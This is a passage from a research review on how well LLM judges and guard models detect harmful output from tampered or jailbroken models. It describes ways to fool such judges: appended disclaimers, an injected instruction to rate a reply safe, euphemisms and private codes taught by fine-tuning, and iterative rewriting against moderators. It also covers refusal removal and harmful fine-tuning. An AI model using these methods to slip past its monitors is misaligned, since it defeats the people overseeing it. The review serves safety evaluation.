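Both prompts told the judge to ignore tone. The general prompt also warned explicitly that a reply which refuses and then gives operational detail is harmful, but the warning was evidently not enough to stop this trick from working. The other prompt was much shorter and told the judge to ignore disclaimers and framing as well, and to look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. Because the prompts differed in length, wording and definition of harm at once, nobody knows which difference mattered.

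The shorter prompt may also have a small drawback. When a lecture about the topic's dangers followed a refusal, the judge wrongly changed 2.3% of its verdicts to "harmful", compared with 0.4% under the general prompt. This effect was not statistically significant in the study's paired test after correcting for the number of additions. The prompt borrowed StrongREJECT's criteria but asked for yes-or-no answers, so its result may not carry over to the full StrongREJECT score, which uses two five-point ratings.

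Zhou and colleagues conclude that different judges have different weaknesses. Their data support this. Most judges hardly reacted to most additions, and the course claim that misled Llama Guard 4 had little effect on GPT-4o-mini. Eiras and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since stories made three judges more lenient and one stricter. ShieldGemma reacted inconsistently even to similar text. Its false negative rate fell from 50% to 28% when harmless text followed the replies, but rose to 90% when harmless text came both before and after them.

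The argument that judges are fragile in general rests on how little effort these tests needed. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine additions by hand and did not search for better ones. Eiras and colleagues tried three kinds of added text and found at least one that raised the false negative rate of every judge in their main test. They also tested a general-purpose judge, Selene Mini, by appending a short passage telling it to call the reply safe. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 10%, because it called most harmful replies safe and most harmless ones harmful. A systematic search would probably find more weaknesses, including in judges that resisted the nine additions.

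The narrower reading fits the evidence better for ordinary tampering tests, in which nobody is trying to fool the judge. Researchers can choose a judge that resists common changes of tone, or change the grading prompt and check whether the errors disappear. But they can't always change the prompt. For example, Zhou and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 in its own fixed format, without a grading prompt.

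They also did not test WildGuard, ShieldGemma or the fine-tuned HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges, and their chat models were small or mid-sized. Style is only one source of variation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy also changes with the attack and the model that wrote the reply.

### Euphemism and coded words

Suppose the tampered model from the earlier example again gives a sourdough recipe, but calls the starter "the pet" and the oven "the kennel". The quantities and times are the same, and a reader who knows the code can follow every step. A judge without the code might still rate the reply 4 for specificity but lower its convincingness rating from 3 to 1, because the text appears to be about dog care. The StrongREJECT score would fall from 0.625 to 0.375, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the reply would no longer count as a success. Telling the judge to ignore tone would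 not help, because the judge has not recognised the content.

Keyword scoring is the simplest example of the problem. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of harmful fine-tuning, used a harm score that counted listed words such as "illegal" and "drug". A dangerous answer that contained none of these words scored 0, while a polite refusal that mentioned harm and illegality scored 30. The score could therefore fall after a successful attack, because the model no longer produced refusals containing the listed words.

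Softer wording affects model judges even though they do not depend on a fixed list of terms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared four guard models on harmful requests that expressed the same intent at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the softest versions, 77% of the middle ones and 94% of the bluntest.

Even the best of the four guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, passed 153 of 344 requests at a level of wording that the model under test would answer. In the experiment with fixed additions, almost nothing changed the verdicts of its 20-billion-parameter version. Resistance to added text is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will handle euphemism. However, the guards were judging prompts, and a softly worded request contains less evidence of harm than a detailed answer would.

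*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) tested toxicity classifiers on toxic replies written by language models, which used devices such as euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor instead of swear words. Between 58% and 97% of these replies went undetected, depending on the classifier. The classifiers are now several years old, and they were meant to detect abuse, not assistance with harmful tasks.

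More recent models can recognise a good deal of coded language. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and two trained annotators marked whether each contained an indirect or coded expression. About 45% did. Given four examples but no further guidance, GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of the posts correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.2% and DeepSeek V4 79.8%.

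The researchers then expanded the models' instructions with descriptions of 11 ways people hide meaning. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, 83.2% and 82.8%. The next table shows the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 detected for the three ways closest to euphemism.

| How the post hides its meaning | Posts | Detected without the list | Detected with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes something without naming it | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
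| Uses a metaphor or an associated word | 45 | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Gives an existing expression a new meaning | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |

Existing expressions with new meanings were the hardest of the three, and GPT-5.4 missed 29% of those posts even with the list. They are also the closest to the sourdough example. Firoozfar and colleagues defined the categories themselves, so the comparison may favour their list over others. The list also increased false alarms. When GPT-5.4 marked the exact words it thought were coded, 79% of its selections were right without the list and 71% with it.

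The models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of which contained coded language. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 58% without the list and 70% with it. DeepSeek V4's was 55% without the list, barely better than calling every review uncoded, and 63% with it.

A judge has to detect coded language and also decide whether it is harmful. People also use such language to discuss sensitive subjects without losing visibility on a platform, and Firoozfar and colleagues warn that a coded expression is not in itself evidence of harm. A judge that flagged every euphemism would miss fewer harmful outputs but would wrongly flag harmless ones.

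*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the harm itself. Its 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that directs users elsewhere. Seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as moderators and missed 38.4% of the posts on average. Every post had passed a platform's own moderation before users reported it, so the miss rate applies to unusually evasive text.

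Another model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's verdicts and explanations to improve its approach. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed moderation and a comparison model still recognised the harmful intent. The average success rate reached 80.3%, with a high of 91.7% for pornography and a low of 62.5% for abuse.

Human reviewers checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They found harmful intent in 84% of those that the comparison model had counted as still harmful and in 77% of those it had rejected as unclear, so Jian and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds. The rates also depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73% with a DeepSeek model as the rewriter but 12% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused to rewrite the posts or made them harmless.

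Training on more examples helped little. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller moderators on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. After 12 rounds of rewriting, the attack's success rate against one moderator had fallen from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the rates against the other two had risen slightly. Moderators trained on known code words may still not recognise new ones.

### From posts to technical answers

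A judge of a tampered model's outputs usually has an advantage over the moderators in *EvoHarmBench*, because it sees the harmful request as well as the reply, while they saw only the post. If the request asks for a sourdough recipe, a judge is more likely to work out what "the pet" is. The moderators' instructions were also lenient. The one for advertising told them to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient. This leniency affected the original and rewritten posts alike, so it can't explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%, but it makes both figures poor estimates of how often a strict judge would err.

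Most tampering tests also don't involve rewriting replies over many rounds until the judge passes them. *TamperBench* even selects in the opposite direction, reporting the setting that the judge scores as most harmful. The 38.4% figure is therefore closer to an ordinary test than 80.3% is, but neither is an estimate of a judge's false negative rate on tampered models.

The kind of harm differs too. A gambling advertisement can be vague because it works as soon as a reader understands the hint. A technical answer needs exact materials, amounts and steps, so a metaphor that blurs them makes it less useful. Some euphemistic answers that a judge scores low may therefore deserve the low score. But a code that only swaps one name for another, as in the sourdough example, keeps every quantity and doesn't make the answer less useful. Many of the Chinese posts also relied on split characters or words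 that sound alike, which is closer to encoded text than to euphemism.

Strangers have to be able to understand codes on social media, so a model can learn many of them from public text, but a tampered model's code could be private. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to communicate in a cipher, and fine-tuning could presumably also teach a model a private vocabulary that no judge could have learned in advance. As with a cipher, a researcher who did the fine-tuning could restore the original terms before judging. If someone else tampered with the model, the best clue might be a reply that gives precise instructions on a subject unrelated to the request. A judge would probably reject such a reply as off-topic, so a person would have to read it.

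## What do judges make of damaged or incoherent output?

Judges can also err on text that isn't obfuscated. A tampered model may repeat itself, ignore the question or write fluent nonsense, and the judge must still decide whether the reply is harmful. Judges seem to mark down at least some plain gibberish, but they can give high scores to replies that look like harmful answers yet contain nothing usable.

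They can also make the opposite mistake. The sourdough recipe that scored 0.625 earlier allowed only four minutes for the dough to rise, so it wouldn't work, but it counts as a success with a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose another tampered model gives the right quantities and times in broken sentences, then repeats the list until it reaches its length limit. A judge might rate this reply 4 for specificity but only 2 for convincingness, for a score of (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. That doesn't exceed the cut-off, so the test would count the usable recipe as safe and the useless one as harmful.

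### What damage looks like

Some odd output comes from base models, which have been trained on general text but not trained further to act as chat assistants. A base model often continues a harmful request as if completing a document, instead of replying to it.

Defences can also damage a model. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to eight-billion-parameter models and examined why some of the models then did badly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. One defence, CTRL, which retrains the model on rewritten data, cut the accuracy of two Llama 3 models from about 40% to 8%. The chat version kept repeating the answer to a worked example in the prompt instead of answering the new question. Without worked examples, it gave wrong answers or repeated a single word, and about a fifth of its answers contained stray phrases from the instructions for rewriting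 the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so CTRL's training method may not be the cause. Another defence, T-Vaccine, produced a model that copied the worked examples word for word or stopped before reaching an answer.

A third defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. In 22% of its exam answers, the TAR model ignored the requested format and gave no letter, usually writing out one of the options instead. The scoring program looked only for letters, so it marked these answers wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a model grade the same exam answers, accuracy rose from 18% to 24%. The program had therefore rejected some correct answers because of their form, which is the same mistake as dismissing the garbled but usable recipe. Most of TAR's loss of accuracy was still real, since the other published defences they tested stayed above 40%.

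Some defences damage the model on purpose. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests SEAM, which trains a model so that learning harmful answers also reduces its general ability. If SEAM works, an attacker ends up with a model that complies but is too damaged to help. A judge that counted compliance would then record the defence as a failure, even though it worked as intended.

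Kuo and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier as their judge, and it rated harmful fine-tuning as successful on 73.4% of requests against SEAM and 76.6% against the undefended model. We can't tell from these rates alone whether SEAM failed to damage the model or caused damage that the classifier didn't detect.

The same uncertainty affects their main attack, which removes the refusal direction from the weights. Removing too much makes the output incoherent, so Kuo and colleagues tried three strengths at each layer, up to 96 edits in all, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any edit produced a harmful reply. They measured general ability after only one preselected edit. On the undefended model, that edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, the exam that MMLU-Pro extends, from 68% to 67%. This suggests that the chosen edit did little damage, but some of the others may have produced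 damaged text that the classifier accepted.

### A limit on lost ability

*TamperBench* deals with this problem by excluding any attack setting that reduces the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences.

Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text. Three fine-tune it on harmful requests and answers, one of them in French. Three more add a fixed framing to the harmful training examples, such as a claim of educational purpose. The last leaves the weights unchanged and optimises extra input to the model until it complies. It needs seven to eight times as much compute per run as the others, so it used one fixed configuration instead of a search over 40 configurations.

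Each trial received a StrongREJECT score and an accuracy score on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The lowest acceptable accuracy was set relative to the model's accuracy before the attack, so for Qwen3-8B, which started at 59%, it was about 53%.

Without this limit, the full fine-tuning setting with the highest StrongREJECT score left Qwen3-8B at 18% on exam questions, where random guessing would give about 10%. The highest score had gone to a version of the model that had lost most of its ability to answer those questions. Hossain and colleagues conclude that such a model may look harmful on this metric without being able to give much practical help. They infer this from the exam result, since they didn't read any of Qwen3-8B's replies by hand.

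The main finding of *TamperBench* doesn't depend on wrecked models, since at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74 even with the limit. The limit is also a fair way to test defences that are meant to make a model collapse. It discards settings in which the collapse happens, so a high score means the search found settings that avoid it. Under harmful attacks, the average score with one such defence, SDD, was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

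The framed training examples also produced off-format replies. The attack that scored highest on 14 of the 21 models teaches the model to open its answers with a warning and a claim of educational use. Similar additions led some judges to rate harmful replies as safe in the experiments described earlier. GPT-4o-mini with the StrongREJECT rubric still gave this attack an average score of 0.84, so the opening can't have misled it very often.

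MMLU-Pro accuracy can be a poor guide to the skills that a dangerous biology answer would need. In the 28 cases where it fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test fell by as much 79% to 89% of the time. A test of biology research skills showed no such relationship. A tampered model could therefore lose those skills and stay within the limit on MMLU-Pro loss, or exceed the limit with the skills intact.

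Multiple-choice accuracy can also hold steady while written answers get worse. When Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model defended with TAR, its MMLU accuracy rose from 47.4% to 48.4%, but on ordinary instructions the overlap between its answers and reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The limit also offers little protection when a model is already damaged. The Llama models defended with CTRL and T-Vaccine scored 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro before the attacks, so a relative drop of 10% is less than one percentage point. After the harmful attacks, they still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT. The judge may have given poor answers high scores, or the harmful fine-tuning may have restored the models' ability to write coherently. MMLU-Pro may also have exaggerated the damage. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Hossain and colleagues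 found that CTRL sharply reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy but left a helpfulness rating about the same.

### Resistance or low ability?

A model can get a low StrongREJECT score by refusing or by complying badly. Researchers can tell which happened from the rubric judge's separate ratings. A refusal scores zero, so a model's average score equals the share of requests it didn't refuse multiplied by its average score on those requests.

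The table applies this to four Qwen3 models, using averages over the harmful attacks in *TamperBench*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model after tampering | Average score | Requests refused | Average score of replies that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 10% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 12% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 9% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 15% | 0.89 |

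The smallest model scored 0.76, which is 0.08 lower than the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly because its answers were less specific and less convincing. It refused only slightly more often, which explains about 0.02 of the gap, so its lower score is weak evidence of better resistance to tampering. Qwen3-4B, which had received further training after its base version, also scored 0.76, but refusals explain roughly two-thirds of its gap with Qwen3-4B-Base, so it is the only one of the two 0.76 models that shows much sign of a surviving safeguard.

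The TAR model described above still refused 38% of requests after harmful tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so lost ability can't fully explain its low score.

This method depends on the judge rating quality correctly, and neither rating measures whether an answer is true. When Qwen3-0.6B-Base complied, its replies scored 0.86, not far below the 0.93 of a model with 13 times as many parameters. The two models presumably differ much more in knowledge than in these scores. The judge may be scoring answers highly because they look detailed, or StrongREJECT's deliberately easy requests may be within reach of even a very small model.

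### What ten replies can show

Hossain and colleagues also read 160 replies themselves and sorted them into six categories. They took ten replies from each of eight models before tampering and ten after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Here are the totals over all eight models.

| What the reply does | Before tampering | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 29 | 55 |
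| Continues the request, then answers | 8 | 13 |
| Continues the request without answering | 17 | 6 |
| Refuses | 13 | 4 |
| Is incoherent | 12 | 1 |

The sixth category was no output, which probably accounts for the two replies missing from the table.

Incoherent replies became rarer after tampering. Most had come from two untampered models, with five of ten from Qwen3-4B and four of ten from the base version of Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on requests paired with answers seems to have taught some models to reply properly. Tampering can therefore make output easier to judge when its settings are well chosen.

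A low baseline score can be misleading if the original model follows instructions poorly. Before tampering, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 on StrongREJECT and the chat version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues think the base model's poor instruction following probably explains the difference. Under the worst attack, every undefended model of this size reached at least 0.86. Someone who looked only at the rise from 0.31 might conclude that the attack had removed a strong safeguard, when the model may mostly have learned to answer.

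Ten replies are too few to estimate a rate. If five are incoherent, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and if none are, it could still be as high as 31%. A small sample is more useful for finding common faults, since a fault that affects 30% of replies has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten. One that affects 5% has only a 40% chance. Reading ten replies is therefore a quick way to find out that a baseline model is broken, but it could easily miss an occasional failure.

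The reading also doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recorded the form of each reply, and they note that a direct answer could still be safe or unhelpful.

### Harmful in form, empty in content

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that a StrongREJECT judge overrated replies from models that had been damaged and then fine-tuned. They damaged the models by zeroing the weights that contributed most to harmful answers and least to ordinary ones, at most about 0.001% of the total. They did this to study how models produce harmful text and do not present it as a finished defence.

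When a model with zeroed weights also had its ability to refuse removed, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. The judge correctly gave these answers lower scores. With refusal removed and the opening of a harmful answer supplied, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 before the weights were zeroed and 0.35 afterwards.

Fine-tuning the damaged models on 30 harmful examples partly restored their scores. But when Orgad and colleagues read the replies, they found that many had the headings, numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but lacked the details that would make it work. Others changed the subject or ended before reaching anything useful.

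StrongREJECT often gave these replies and complete ones similar scores. Asked for a tool that generates fake business reviews, the undamaged model gave a specification and scored 0.95, while the damaged model gave only a name and a one-sentence description and scored 0.81. Asked for a poem praising a genocide, the undamaged model wrote one and scored 0.36. The damaged model's poem condemned the genocide but was wrongly scored higher, at 0.47.

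Orgad and colleagues therefore added a second judge, the general model Command A, which rated each reply's usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10. They told it to consider only what the model had added to the attacker's opening words. Those words already sound compliant, so a judge that scores the whole text may give the model credit for them.

The undamaged models had a median usefulness score of 9. The damaged models scored lower, with more of their replies rated between 1 and 4. If StrongREJECT had been the only measure, the fine-tuning would have seemed to undo more of the damage than it did.

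The paired examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The second judge is also a model, and it is probably better at spotting missing details than false ones. A one-sentence description is obviously not a working tool, but noticing that four minutes is too short for dough to rise takes some knowledge of baking, and noticing an equivalent mistake in a chemistry answer may take a chemist.

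### Should incoherence have its own label?

A judge that must choose between "harmful" and "safe" has no suitable label for gibberish. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gave incoherent output its own label when comparing the WildGuard judge with human readers. The paper studied untampered one-billion-parameter models under prompt attacks, but small models also produce broken text.

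A simple program first removed replies that repeated themselves or echoed the prompt. Chang and colleagues also tried having another model, Qwen3-8B, judge whether each reply was valid. In a pilot with 100 replies, this check flagged six, none of which the human annotators had labelled incoherent. Six flags are too few to measure the check's accuracy, but they give no reason to trust it. On twelve of the models, the check also flagged 8% to 10% of refusals, although its instructions treated a refusal as valid. The researchers recorded the flags but didn't use them to change any results.

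People also found incoherence hard to define. In one set of 1,200 replies, one annotator marked 96 as incoherent and the other marked 24. Their agreement across all four labels (refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent) was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 on the simpler question of whether a reply was a refusal. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with WildGuard's.

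Among 1,148 coherent replies, WildGuard classified 212 human-labelled refusals as compliance but only 10 compliant replies as refusals. Under the annotation guide, a reply counted as a refusal if it kept the frame of the request but left out the content. Some of the 212 may have been such replies, which resemble the empty answers that Orgad and colleagues found.

Researchers also have to decide how to count incoherent replies in the success rate. Suppose a damaged model gives 30 harmful replies, 30 refusals and 40 incoherent replies. The success rate is 30% if incoherent replies count as safe, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if everything except a refusal counts as a success. Chang and colleagues left them out, and including them hardly changed their comparisons between models. The choice could determine the result for a badly damaged model, so researchers need to report the number of incoherent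 replies alongside the rate.

### Willingness or usable content?

These studies define a harmful reply differently. Chang and colleagues told their annotators to count an attempt to fulfill a harmful request as harmful even if it helped little. Orgad and colleagues' second judge scored only how much a reply helped.

Willingness is worth scoring for several reasons. Most safeguards train a model to refuse, so the refusal rate shows directly whether that training survived. A willing but incompetent model can also be a warning about more capable ones. Under the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues measured a score of 0.83 for Llama 3 8B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B. An attacker who gets a poor answer can ask again or try a different edit. Harassment or hate speech may do harm without containing any accurate information. Willingness is also easier to label, because readers need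 no specialist knowledge.

One reason to score usable content is that a useless answer gives an attacker little help. Scoring only willingness can also mislead a search for the worst attack, because settings that wreck the model may get the highest scores. It would also count a defence like SEAM as a failure even when SEAM had made the model useless to an attacker. However, low usefulness can reflect a weak model rather than an effective safeguard, as with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the same safeguard might fail on a model that knows more.

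The better score depends on the claim. Willingness is the right measure of whether tampering has stopped a model from refusing, provided that researchers count incoherent replies separately. Showing that the tampered model would help someone cause harm requires evidence that its answers are correct, which StrongREJECT's ratings for specificity and convincingness don't provide. The average StrongREJECT score is hard to interpret alone because it mixes willingness with apparent quality. Researchers who use the rubric judge can report the refusal rate and the quality of the other replies separately without extra grading. They can also report any change in the model's general ability.

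The choice of score can also change which tampered models look worst. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other harmfulness scores across 48 combinations of model and attack. The changes in StrongREJECT after tampering had rank correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with the changes in the other scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The lowest correlation was with a score that rates how far a reply violates a usage policy.

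## Does a judge's accuracy on one attack carry over to another?

A judge's accuracy on one attack often doesn't carry over to another. The HarmBench classifier missed about 3% of harmful replies in one human-labelled set and 44% in another. Judges' errors also vary with the model that wrote the reply and the subject of the request. No published study appears to check one judge against human labels on the outputs of several tampering attacks, so most of the evidence again comes from prompt attacks.

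Researchers who borrow a judge from earlier work assume that its accuracy carries over. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output. Of these papers, 39 used existing classifiers as judges, 35 used general models, and 13 used human annotation, often alongside a model. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

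### What has to stay the same

A judge's accuracy transfers from one attack to another if its false negative rate and false positive rate are the same on both attacks' outputs. Equal overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose half the replies are harmful. A judge that misses 5% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 25% of the harmless ones is right 85% of the time, and so is a judge that misses 25% and wrongly flags 5%. But the first judge's verdicts would give an attack success rate of 60% and the second's would give 40%, when the true rate is 50%.

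Precision, as an earlier example showed, can change even if both error rates stay the same. If h is the share of outputs that are truly harmful, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, then

precision = h × (1 − FNR) / [h × (1 − FNR) + (1 − h) × FPR]

Precision is the share of all outputs that the judge flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags. Here is the precision of a judge whose error rates are both fixed at 10%.

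| Share of outputs that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

Wan and colleagues attacked two open-weight chat models with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and found only 48 successes. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of them and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992 replies, so its false positive rate was 2% but its precision was 69%. If half the replies had been harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of 98%.

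A judge that often flags harmless replies can still have high precision on a badly tampered model. If 90% of the model's replies are harmful, a judge that misses 10% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones has a precision of 94%.

### Five attacks, four models and four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the largest audit of how judges cope with such changes. It divides distribution shift into three parts. Attack shift occurs because an attack can distort the text a model produces. Model shift occurs because models write differently from one another. Data shift occurs because some subjects are harder to judge than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence.

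Researchers sent 100 harmful requests, chosen at random from HarmBench's test set, to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and Qwen3 32B. They used five attacks, none of which alters the model's weights.

| Attack | What it does | Use of a judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged and samples replies | None |
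| GCG | Adds an optimised string to the request | None |
| PAIR | Has a second model keep rewriting the request | Feedback on each rewrite |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Adds a string optimised with the judge's scores | Built into the optimisation |
| Best-of-N | Makes small random changes and samples many replies | Picks out a reply that it flags |

People rated the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers on whether the reply was harmful in 95% of cases.

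They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The comparison used 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

Most results were not far above that. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. JailJudge's AUROC on replies from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG (guessing gives 0.5). AUROC doesn't depend on a judge's cut-off, so changing the cut-off would not have fixed the problem. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

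The effect of an attack depended on the model. Direct prompting produced some of the hardest replies to judge from Llama 3.1 8B but easier ones from the larger Gemma. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's accuracy on an attack once and apply the result to every model. However, the 20 combinations of attack and model averaged only 137 replies each, so a typical figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The gap between 45% and 58% is only modest evidence of a real difference, especially since those are among the more extreme results.

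### How bad is "close to chance"?

The paper says that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations. This is true of the replies the researchers labelled, but they labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That excluded nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge.

Here are invented results for a second judge on 1,000 replies, 150 of which a first judge has flagged.

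| | Replies | Second judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the first judge | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless, flagged by the first judge | 60 | 20 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 840 | 835 |

The second judge is right on 930 of the 1,000 replies, or 93%. Among the flagged replies, it is right on 78% of the harmful ones and 33% of the harmless ones, which would give an accuracy of 56% on a set with equal numbers of each. A judge can therefore score near 50% on flagged replies and still be highly accurate on everything an attack produces.

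The audit shows that these four judges are poor at telling whether StrongREJECT was right to flag a reply. This is a serious weakness because false alarms inflate an attack's success rate, and it makes a second judge a poor check on the first. But the audit measures the four judges' false negatives only on harmful replies that StrongREJECT had caught.

The selection may matter less for tampered models. A model that has lost its safeguards seldom refuses, so a test of it includes few refusals, which are easy to judge and would raise the judge's accuracy. The judge mostly has to tell usable answers from empty or broken ones, which is closer to the task in the audit.

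Two percentages in the paper also appear to be swapped. It gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The paper reports that the number of replies falls with each step from 1 to 5 on the rating scale. If so, the three harmful ratings can't cover more than 60% of the replies, which rules out 78%.

On that reading, only about one in five of the labelled flags was correct. That figure pools attacks that contributed different numbers of replies, so it isn't a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision.

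### Judges that fail together

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a researcher could use several and take a majority vote. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this idea with a measure of agreement. If p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, the score is

agreement = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 if they all agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, average agreement was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

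The researchers then tested whether replies that fooled three of the judges also fooled the fourth. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on replies that the other three all misjudged, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

For 971 of the 2,746 replies in the balanced set (about 35%), at most one of the four judges gave the correct label. If the judges were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, the share would be only about 24%.

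Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels. When a reply is mislabelled, every judge that reads it correctly is marked wrong, so mislabelled replies would be overrepresented among those that most judges "fail". The labelling rule could have a similar effect. Because the rule was to score compliance, judges that look for usable content would disagree with the same labels. Agreement in the researchers' review was 95%, so simple labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the pattern, but the rule might explain much of it.

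### The same judge on other replies

The HarmBench classifier does much better on the set that its developers built to validate it, which is the 596 replies that Gao used. They come from many models and attacks, and three people labelled each one. Gao compared the classifier with three small general models, each given a short instruction to answer yes or no. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results, which imply that 270 of the replies were harmful.

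| Judge | Precision | Harmful replies missed | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 3% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 83% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 94% | 3% |

The true success rate was 45%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision but missed five out of every six harmful replies, so checking only the flagged replies would have made the worst judges look good. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, and better wording might have reduced the misses.

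The classifier was 90% accurate here, compared with 45% and 58% on direct prompting in the larger audit. Both studies used HarmBench requests, so the source of the requests can't explain the gap. The selection of flagged replies probably explains much of it. The target models, attacks and labelling rules also differed, and Gao pooled all the attacks, so these results can't show how much each cause contributed.

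Wan and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they sent the same 520 requests to two models, used the same attack on both and had the same person label the replies. The next table shows their results for the HarmBench classifier beside Gao's.

| Replies judged | Truly harmful | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | 270 of 596 | 3% | 16% |
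| GCG on Llama 2 7B (Wan and colleagues) | 22 of 520 | 23% | 1% |
| GCG on Llama 3 8B (Wan and colleagues) | 26 of 520 | 62% | 0% |

The classifier missed 5 of 22 harmful replies from Llama 2 and 16 of 26 from Llama 3. The samples are small, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance if the true rates were equal. Of the 16 missed Llama 3 replies, 14 responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Both models received the same requests, but the attack succeeded on different ones for each.

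OpenAI's moderation tool made a different mistake on the same replies. It wrongly flagged 34 replies from Llama 3 but only 11 from Llama 2. Of the 34, 32 contained standard refusal phrases, and most were answers to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool reads the reply without the request, so a refusal that mentioned a bomb could be flagged. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable when judged by the HarmBench classifier, and Llama 3 when judged by the moderation tool, but the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

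Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a reference point rather than the truth, because one person applied one rule. Under that rule, a reply to a serious request counted as a success if it gave any relevant steps, even ones that would not work. A reply to a milder request, such as one for fake news, had to be capable of causing harm. Another labeller might have counted fewer of the misinformation replies as successes, which would have improved the HarmBench classifier's results.
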